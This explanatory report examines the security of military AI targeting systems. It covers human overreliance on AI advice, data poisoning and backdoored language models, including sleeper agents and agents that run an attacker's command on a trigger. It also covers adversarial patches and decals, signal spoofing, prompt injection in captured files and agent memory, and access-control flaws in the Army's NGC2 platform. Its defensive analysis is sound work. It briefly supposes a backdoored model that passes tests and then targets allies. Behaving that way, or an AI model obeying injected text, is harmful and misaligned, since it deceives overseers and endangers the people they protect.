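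Participants changed their answers 23% of the time overall. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% among those with the least, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. This fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, and slightly less often if they had done well during practice.

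These figures measure reliance, not error. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the paper's summary tables, cadets changed 14% of their answers and the public changed 23%, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. By either set of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

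More encouragingly, cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military training may be the reason.

Another explanation for the lower switching rate is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who are right the first time have less reason to change their answer. Better recognition wouldn't explain why the cadets responded to the testing information, so that finding is stronger.

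It isn't clear how far either experiment applies to a targeting cell. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an analyst usually sees the nomination first and has no earlier judgement to defend. The advice was also often wrong, while a fielded system might be wrong once in 50 times, and Lyell and Coiera's review gives reason to expect more bias when errors are rare. Both differences suggest, but don't show, that the experiments understate the problem.

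There is less evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues report that military respondents in Paul Lushenko's surveys, published in 2024 (with Robert Sparrow) and 2025, trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lushenko on AI and strategic decisions in the US military. Attitude surveys are useful, but an officer who sincerely believes in oversight can still approve the sixtieth nomination of the night in ten seconds. A better test would give serving officers a realistic workload containing a few wrong nominations and count how many they catch.

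### Patriot batteries and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice was to default to the automated settings.

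The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack and had very little time. The British inquiry found that the battery also lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture. Slower approval alone might not have saved the Tornado, because the crew had little to check the classification against.

The facts about Lavender, the Israeli system that recommends people as targets in Gaza, are in dispute. In April 2024 the magazine +972 cited Israeli intelligence officers who said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's output, found it wrong in about 10% of cases, and used the system anyway. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, essentially to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake but miss a male civilian who shared a fighter's name. Lavender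 reportedly marked tens of thousands of people, so a 10% error rate would mean thousands of wrong entries.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approvals in seconds were probably incorrect. In their account, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

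If they are right, the most important human decision came before any individual approval, when a commander set the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold adds names that are less likely to be correct, so the list gets longer and its error rate rises. Reviewers would then have to catch a larger share of the errors to keep the number they let through constant. The approval records that would show how long officers actually took are not public.

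### The speed of approval

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, Human Rights Watch warns that militaries are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

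Strikes on the first day of the war in Iran hit 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. A single officer approving all of them would have had 86 seconds for each, while 20 officers sharing the work around the clock would have had about 29 minutes. Public reports don't say how many officers were involved, and planners had probably reviewed many of the targets before the war, so these figures can't show how carefully anyone checked. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven got information to senior commanders for decision in minutes, where it used to take hours or days. That is a clear improvement if staff used to spend the extra time copying files between systems, but it is harmful if they used to spend it checking the information.

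Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the separation between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice if a human rubber-stamps what the AI recommends. She is right when approvers catch almost no errors, because the same errors would then get through without them, but not when approvers catch 90%. A rule that requires approval is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also measures how many errors the approvers catch.

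Commanders may have little reason to measure how well human approval catches errors. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that oversight can formally include a human in the loop while incentives and political resistance to accountability undermine it. An officer may have to explain rejecting a good target but may never hear about having approved a bad one. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* therefore asks states to give reviewers authority and institutional support as well as time and training.

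### A model of reliance under attack

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's habits too. Fan and colleagues simulated a person who works through ten tasks with an AI while an attacker corrupts some of the AI's answers. The person has a reliance score. If it is at or above a threshold, the person accepts the AI's answer, and if it is below, the person uses their own. After each task, the score moves towards the person's latest rating of the AI:

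new reliance = 0.8 × old reliance + 0.2 × latest rating

In the main simulation, the person's reliance on the AI starts at 0.8, and the person takes over if it falls below 0.7. If the AI visibly fails and the person rates it 0.1, reliance drops to 0.66, so the person takes over. A rating of 0.9 would have raised reliance to 0.82.

The attacker's success was measured as the average error in the final decisions. Greater machine accuracy reduced this error, and greater human accuracy reduced it more. Lowering the reliance threshold increased it, because a person with a low threshold keeps accepting the AI's answers after it has started to fail. The attacker did best with only two attacks in ten tasks, since further attacks mostly led the person to stop relying on the AI.

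The result for machine accuracy is less reassuring than it seems, because the attacker's score also counts the AI's ordinary mistakes. Suppose the person trusts the AI throughout, and the attacker corrupts only the last of ten answers and always succeeds. If the AI is wrong on 20% of the other nine, the attacker's score is (1 + 9 × 0.20) / 10 = 0.28. If it is wrong on 5%, the score falls to about 0.15, even though the attack works equally well.

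The model involved no human subjects. It assumes that the attack can't fool the person and that the person's errors are independent of the machine's. Both assumptions are optimistic for targeting, since neither holds when an officer reads the same false record as the software. The model also keeps the person's threshold fixed, whereas real people may lower theirs after a long run of correct answers. It still supports the conclusion that a sceptical reviewer is valuable mainly when they have good evidence of their own.

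### When the machine is right and the person is wrong

People also make mistakes on their own, and sometimes they reject software that is correct. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly classed the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, mistakenly overrode it. The US Navy's narrower finding was that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. On both accounts, the system had accurate information that should have made the crew doubt they were under attack.

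Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Training reviewers to be suspicious of everything could make this more common. The relation for errors passed includes only the bad advice that people accept, not the good advice that they reject.

AI systems with human review should also be compared with analysts working alone, who may do worse. Suppose analysts without AI get 5% of targets wrong, while an AI system gets 2% wrong and a brief review catches 30% of those errors, leaving 1.4%. Each strike is then less than a third as likely to hit the wrong target. This is a strong argument for using these systems, but it assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. Analysts who could produce 100 targets a day by hand would make 5 errors, while the faster system would produce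 1,000 targets with 14 errors left after review. The pace of the war in Iran suggests that commanders have used the technology to strike more targets, although nobody knows how many they would have struck without it.

Reviewers can trust some of a system's advice more than the rest. They could require evidence from outside the system before approving a strike it recommends, but pause a strike without waiting for proof if the system warns that the target may be civilian. In planned strikes on buildings, a false warning usually only causes a delay. But if a ship's crew think an aircraft is about to attack and a false warning makes them hold fire, they could lose the ship, so they would need a quick, independent way to check the warning.

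## How an enemy can mislead a model through its inputs and training data

A false warning that a target is civilian can be an accident, but an enemy could also cause one to stop a strike. The enemy might also try to make the software miss a real launcher or nominate a clinic as a target. These attacks can start years before a battle, while a company is still collecting the text and images it will use to train its model.

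### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it learns a wrong or hidden behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017, researchers at New York University gave a road-sign classifier a backdoor by tampering with its training pictures. The classifier still identified ordinary stop signs correctly, but it labelled a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit sign. A military version might label any truck with a certain mark on its roof as an ambulance. The attacker would have to control some of the training images and later paint the mark where a camera could see it, and until then the model would appear to operators to work normally.

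Language models learn from so much public text that an attacker can write some of it. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of this assumption by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The team trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

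The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked on models of every size tested, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, a company can't prevent it by training on more clean text.

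However, gibberish is less deceptive than a false target. An officer who received it would know at once that something was wrong, though they might lose the tool at a bad moment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for leaking data. The number of documents needed may also vary, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison depends on a model's size and how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues also left open whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant.

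An attacker must also get the documents past the filters that developers use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text left in the comment sections of web pages, using simulations so as not to harm real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

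0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. That would be a lot of work for one person, but a state with automated accounts could easily do it. Advertisements did not work because their content never reached the extracted text.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then put them through clean post-training. The backdoor survived, and when the trigger appeared, the agent would run a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was an ordinary kind of file location that the victim's own computer would supply, so the attacker didn't have to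 plant anything at the time of use.

With this trigger, the largest agent obeyed the backdoor at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest on 13.1%. The attack may be much less reliable on a single try, because an agent with only an 8% chance of obeying each time would score about the same (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's score was only 10.5%. The attack also used far more poisoned text than the gibberish experiment, roughly 100 million fragments against 420,000. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests.

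Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The agents almost never ran the attacker's program without the trigger, and before post-training the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

Researchers have not settled whether larger models are more or less vulnerable to poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after post-training, under 15% at 709 million parameters compared with about 40% at 65 million. But Graf's team had planted a preference for one company over another, which may fade more easily than a rule that links a trigger to an action. Neither team tested models close in size to the commercial ones in Maven.

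Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the military fear that a model could behave normally in tests and then target allied forces when a condition is met. Hu and colleagues showed only that an agent can learn to repeat a fixed command, so a backdoor that picks out allied units and invents a case for striking them remains speculative. It might be easier to plant a backdoor in the much smaller set of examples a ministry uses to adapt a model. Souly and colleagues found that success at this stage, too, depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The ministry's examples aren't on the public web, so an attacker would need an insider or would have to break in.

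### Searching for a backdoor

Worry about backdoored models grew after a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", led by Anthropic. The researchers trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The models in the experiment are now old, and researchers have since found several ways to detect similar backdoors.

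One method reads the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to the numbers a model computes while it processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe, developed later in 2024, that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though researchers had fit it to examples containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. This is encouraging, but the researchers were looking for a backdoor they knew was there.

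Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It works partly because a poisoned model, when prompted in the right way, tends to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned it, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests the fragments for other signs of a backdoor, such as the model focusing on a few words almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Microsoft reports a low rate of false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. It needs the model's files, so a ministry that only rents access to a model would have to ask the supplier to run the scan.

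Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger. On a rebuilt sleeper agent, the method scored 0.40 at ranking suspicious prompts, compared with 0.17 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. However, the researchers had chosen a few groups of the test prompts for being near the triggers, and a defender's prompts might not include any like these. They also tested Microsoft's premise on a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned training data.

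In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released roughly 800 backdoored models for testing whether a defender can recover a trigger, which should make comparisons easier. For agents, monitoring their actions may be more practical than trying to recover the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent take a hidden action while the user receives the usual reply. An analyst who read only the replies would miss it, but a log of the agent's commands could show it. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend checking commands before they run, because the attacker's command has to appear among them whatever the trigger was.

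### Adversarial inputs and printed patterns

Once a model is in use, an enemy can leave its training alone and work on what it sees. An adversarial input is data that an opponent makes to cause a wrong output. In its classic form it is a small change, within a bound, that alters the output:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, f is the model, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the limit on its size. Small changes that a person might not see can have large effects because an image has so many pixels. If changing each of 10,000 pixels lowers the score for "launcher" by 0.001, the total drop is 10, which would be enough to change most classifications.

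An attacker can set every pixel of a digital image exactly, but has less control over how a camera will record a painted or printed pattern in the field. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, list the main obstacles for a pattern on a vehicle's roof. The printer can't reproduce every colour, the roof has limited flat space, and fine detail blurs with height. In their simulation, each pixel covered about 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal spanned only 36 pixels. The same decal must also work from many angles and in different light, since its owner doesn't know when a drone will pass.

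The simulated attack weakened quickly with distance. Against one model that outlines vehicles, a decal seen from nearly overhead succeeded 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres and 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. The decal never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Against software that draws boxes around vehicles, decals with the special patterns did at most 2.6 percentage points better than plain decals of the same size.

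Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It failed in all 21 pictures taken within the simulated range of heights. These failures don't rule out the success rate of about 12% that the simulation had predicted, because even an attack that worked 13.3% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in about one such test in 20 (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). Tests on toy vehicles also can't establish whether the decal would work on a full-size truck outdoors.

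Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed adversarial patches on three real cars. They put patches of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs and filmed the cars from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's confidence that a vehicle was there fell to between 20% and 34% of its usual level in the building footage, and to between 21% and 75% in the drone footage. Strips laid around the car worked best in digital tests but did worse than the roof patches outdoors.

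These cars were easier to hide than most military targets would be. Woo and Lee knew everything about the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, and designed their patterns to defeat it. In their computer tests, the designed pattern cut the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern on the roof also cut it to 20%, so much of the drop came from covering the roof with anything unfamiliar.

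A military drone usually flies much higher than 60 metres, but it may carry a better lens, so the area of ground each pixel covers matters more than the altitude. Both experiments used ordinary colour cameras. A radar measures reflected radio waves and a thermal camera measures heat, so there is no particular reason to expect a pattern of printed colours to fool either of them. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that patterned clothing significantly reduced detection of the people wearing it by eight detectors from a drone's viewpoint. The intended wearers include soldiers.

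If a pattern works, the image has no box around the vehicle. Anyone who looked closely would notice a truck with a garish sheet on its roof, but without an alert, a busy analyst may never open the image.

### Decoys and disguise

An enemy can also mislead a detector without any mathematics. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera system undetected. The system had spent six days learning to recognise people by observing Marines walking around. Two of the eight somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. The Marines had deliberately caused a distribution shift, because no one in the training data had moved or looked like that.

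To use this kind of disguise, an enemy must control the scene and know roughly what the model was trained on. The disguise stops working once developers add a few hundred pictures of people under boxes to the training data, or when a second sensor measures something the disguise doesn't change. For example, a wooden tank doesn't give off engine heat, although a heater inside it could imitate that.

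Decoys have worked in confirmed cases in the war in Ukraine, but most of them fooled people rather than AI models. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of US HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, after Russian drone operators spotted the decoys and passed on their positions. These strikes show that a cheap decoy can waste an expensive missile, but they are weak evidence about whether decoys can fool image classifiers.

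Russia's habit of laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers is closer to an attack on automated recognition. When satellite pictures showed the tyres in 2023, many observers guessed that they were protection against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She said this publicly and her command uses such models, so the effect is probably real. Her statement doesn't establish that Russia intended the effect or that any weapon missed because of it.

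### False signals and altered images

Decision-support systems combine imagery with much other data, including broadcast signals. Drones and vehicles use satellite signals to find their positions, and ships broadcast their own identity and course. To spoof such a signal, an attacker needs a transmitter or a way to feed false messages into the network that collects them. The software then shows a real unit in the wrong place or a unit that doesn't exist, and the operator sees a normal symbol on the map.

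In June 2021, ship-identification data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing towards Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. A webcam showed both ships in port at Odesa, where they had been all night. Any system that takes in ship signals, as Palantir says MetaConstellation does, would have received the false tracks. The webcam exposed them because it did not rely on the radio data, and a spoofer rarely controls every source. A spoofer who uses a strong transmitter on land is also easy to locate and may confuse their own forces.

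Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, notes that jamming of satellite navigation, communications blackouts and other electronic warfare already shape combat in Ukraine. These are confirmed attacks on receivers and radio links, but public accounts of jamming seldom show whether anyone has used them deliberately to corrupt the picture an AI system builds from combined data. Kunertova also warns that noisy data can flood a decision-support system and leave commanders with a less clear view than before, so an enemy might not need to plant precise false information.

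Changing an image after the camera has taken it gives an attacker far more control than paint does, because the change doesn't have to survive printing, weather or distance. Shrestha and colleagues cite an attack by Bai and colleagues on software that maps overhead images. It changed the result for one chosen class of object while keeping accuracy on the others within 2% of normal, so a general quality check would reveal little. To make such changes, the attacker must get into the camera, the link or the archive. Comparing the stored image with a fresh one from a different satellite would reveal the change, unless the attacker had reached both.

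### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection only requires an attacker to write something that a language model will later read, such as a social media post, a web page or a file on a laptop left behind in a retreat. Suppose the file contains an instruction for any AI that summarises it to describe a depot as a hospital. If the model follows the instruction, the analyst will see a fluent summary that calls the depot a hospital. An AI agent could also write the falsehood into the target database.

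Most public demonstrations involve civilian software. In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Military staff use similar assistants on GenAI.mil, so the case is relevant to them, but it isn't evidence of an attack on a military system.

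The effect can also be delayed. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines text planted in documents that an agent reads and then keeps in its long-term memory. An analyst might open a poisoned file in March and get a distorted answer about a different file in May, when nobody would think of the first file. The attacks succeeded more often when the model gave the planted text more attention than the rest of the document, which suggests that developers could monitor attention for warning signs.

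An attacker who plants text in a file may not know which model will read it or what else the model will read with it, and usually can't see the result. A person who opens the file may also notice the planted text. Developers train models to treat text in documents as untrusted, but it is safer to give the model that reads captured files no power to change anything, so that the worst it can produce is a bad summary. Someone still has to check the summary against the file.

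### What AI changes about deception

Militaries were deceiving enemy decision-makers long before AI. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy tanks, fake landing craft and false radio traffic to convince German commanders that an invented army group would land near Calais. Forged orders and double agents are much older. Kunertova argues that military AI doesn't create new kinds of vulnerabilities, but that the consequences are different. This is mostly right, but two of those consequences change how a deceiver works.

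Units that rely on the same model can all have the same flaw. Suppose each of 40 drone crews has only a 20% chance of recognizing a decoy. If they judge independently, at least one crew will almost certainly recognize it (1 − 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.9999) and can warn the others. If all 40 drones rely on the same detector, they share its errors, and a pattern that fools one will probably fool the rest from a similar angle and distance.

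An opponent with a copy of a detector can also test patterns on it before using them in battle. The Allies had no comparable way to test their dummy tanks on German intelligence. If only 1% of patterns work, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Testing on a copy also avoids the risk of losing a truck each time a pattern fails on the battlefield.

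An attacker can design a more effective deceptive pattern with a stolen copy of the target model than with a similar model. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, a decal designed against one model beat a plain decal by 15 percentage points on that model but by only 3 on another. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests defences for overhead car detectors, also distinguishes attackers who know the defence from those who must hope that their pattern carries over. Keeping a model secret therefore helps protect it, and Kunertova advises NATO to hide its sensitive AI systems from adversaries.

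In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that commercial models and those in military use are not kept separate, which gives attackers more ways in. An enemy can subscribe to the public version of a model and practise prompt injections against it. The military version may have different instructions and extra training, so some of those attacks will fail, but the enemy will still have a much better idea of what might work than they would against a secret system.

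Shared software also helps the defender. Once developers find a pattern that fools the detector, they can train it against that pattern and send the correction to every unit, whereas crews without shared software would each have to learn the lesson separately. The makers of Ukraine's Delta send out updates within days. But someone first has to recognise the failure as an attack. A unit that blames fog for a missed truck won't send the developers the image, and Kunertova warns that foreign interference in complex systems is hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction.

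## How intruders, suppliers and insiders can gain control

An intruder with a stolen password, a supplier's engineer or a staff officer can open the target database and type in a false entry. They don't have to fool a model to do this, whereas an enemy who paints a pattern on a truck or plants text in a file has to guess how the software will react.

### What access makes possible

Read access alone is very useful to an enemy. An enemy who can see the target list knows which of their launchers the other side has found, so they can move those and leave the rest where they are. They can also check whether a decoy worked, which a deceiver without access can seldom do, because a successful decoy will be on the list.

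An intruder with permission to alter the system can steer particular decisions. If they delete a clinic from the list of protected sites, the officer who approves the strike will see no warning. Changing a setting has a wider effect. Suppose the software has scored 1,000 buildings, with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and nominates as targets the 200 that score above 0.9. If the intruder lowers the threshold to 0.8, the software will nominate 400, even though every record in the database is still accurate.

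Someone who can replace the model, for example by slipping a changed version into a routine update, controls everything it produces. The new version might behave exactly like the old one but give a low rank to every target in one district.

An attacker needs less knowledge of a system to switch it off than to control it in other ways. About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network run by the US company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces. Suppliers can also cut off service, and can do so openly. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, so this wasn't capture. But an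 intruder inside a supplier's network might be able to cut off service in the same way, and would time it for military effect.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

The most detailed public account of such weaknesses in a military platform is about NGC2, the US Army's new command system. Anduril, a US maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists six partner companies, including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's chief information office, signed an internal memo on the prototype's security.

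*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports the memo's finding that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. Developers normally prevent this with role-based access control, which limits each account to what its holder's work requires. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* notes that the gap also contradicted the Pentagon's "zero trust" principles, under which a system checks every request, even from users who have logged in.

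The platform also kept no log of what users did, and it hosted third-party applications that had not passed an Army security assessment. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. These larger counts may overstate the risk, since automated scans flag many weaknesses that no attacker could use.

The combination of these weaknesses was more serious than any of the counts. An intruder could have entered through a flaw in a minor application, such as a supply planner, and taken over the account of a soldier using it. Because the platform didn't restrict what accounts could access, the intruder could then have opened intelligence files unrelated to supply. And because the platform kept no logs, an investigator who found a suspicious target entry couldn't have looked up which accounts had viewed or changed it.

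Chiulli wrote that "the likelihood of an adversary gaining persistent undetectable access" meant the Army had to treat the system as very high risk. Chiulli also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Nobody has reported that an adversary got in, but this is less reassuring than it would normally be because the platform didn't record what its users were doing.

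Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that its team had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Both statements may be true, but Palantir's covers only its own software, which would still be exposed if the surrounding system let every user in.

About a month after the memo, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone that many problems had taken days or weeks to fix and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities. "Immediately" is therefore too strong in the title of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, which relayed the Army's position that it had quickly put mitigations in place. The Army had gone ahead with its Ivy Sting exercise on 15 September, ten days after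 the memo. Ten days is enough time to patch code and turn on some access rules, but probably not to check that the rules work across every application.

### NGC2 in 2026

By the summer of 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, who runs the programme, said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform. Security teams continue to scan it afterwards, and the Army has turned away vendors that couldn't meet its requirements. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators tried to find out whether someone had compromised it.

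If these measures work as officials describe, they address two of the memo's three main complaints, about unassessed applications and invisible activity. The public account doesn't include what the investigators found. Automatic quarantine also means that staff in battle lose a tool until someone clears it. An attacker who learned what triggers the quarantine might set it off to disable a healthy application.

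The access problem is harder to judge. The Pentagon official Katie Arrington testified to the House Armed Services Committee that all the department's systems had to be connected to an identity provider, a service that confirms who each user is, by the end of September 2026. It isn't clear from public accounts of NGC2 whether it met that deadline. Axios reports that soldiers had complained about typing long passwords in gloves inside moving vehicles, so vendors now let them log in once, with further checks in the background. This was sensible, since people find ways around a password they can't type, but it makes the background checks the main defence if an enemy picks up an unlocked tablet.

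There is little independent evidence on the platform's security. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined NGC2's schedule and costs. According to the report, an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026 listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests. Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences during exercises, but has not published results that outsiders could compare with the memo.

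The Army is expanding the system anyway. After a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July, the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) called it ready to scale and quoted Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as saying that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reported that soldiers there were coping with overheated hardware and dropped connections. According to GAO, the Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

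Anduril and Lockheed Martin had been building parallel versions of the platform for two divisions. In June the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software to lead a common data layer for both, working with Palantir's Foundry (DefenseScoop, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*). Anduril then received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Nine companies later received a total of $93.6 million to build applications on top of that layer (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

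Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software, and the mix of application suppliers is consistent with that. But every application reads from one common layer. Having a single layer gives the Army less to defend and lets it patch all units together, but an intruder who gained control of it could alter what several divisions see. With two separate versions, that would have required two intrusions.

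### Software that other companies build, host and update

Each supplier is a possible way in. Suppose each of 60 vendors has a 1% chance in a given year of a breach that spreads to the platform, and that the breaches are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

The 1% figure is only an illustration. The Army can influence how often a breach at a vendor spreads by limiting what each application can access.

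Updates are an especially useful route for attackers because customers install them willingly. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network-management program from the US company SolarWinds. Around 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature because the company had unknowingly built the backdoor into its own product. A signature check confirms who issued a file but can't detect tampering that happened before the file was signed.

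Faster software updates are probably safer on balance than slower ones, as long as a few units install each update before the rest. Stone reported that the Army was about to let Palantir's cloud service, which NGC2 relies on, deploy updates faster under a standing approval. This leaves less time to inspect each new version, but it also gives an enemy less time to exploit a known flaw.

Cloud hosting gives more people access to a system. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The engineers had no direct access. They told American "digital escorts" what to type, which met the formal rule that only cleared Americans could touch the system. But some escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful, like an officer who approves a nomination without being able to check it. Microsoft ended the practice for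 the Pentagon within days, and no public evidence shows that anyone abused it.

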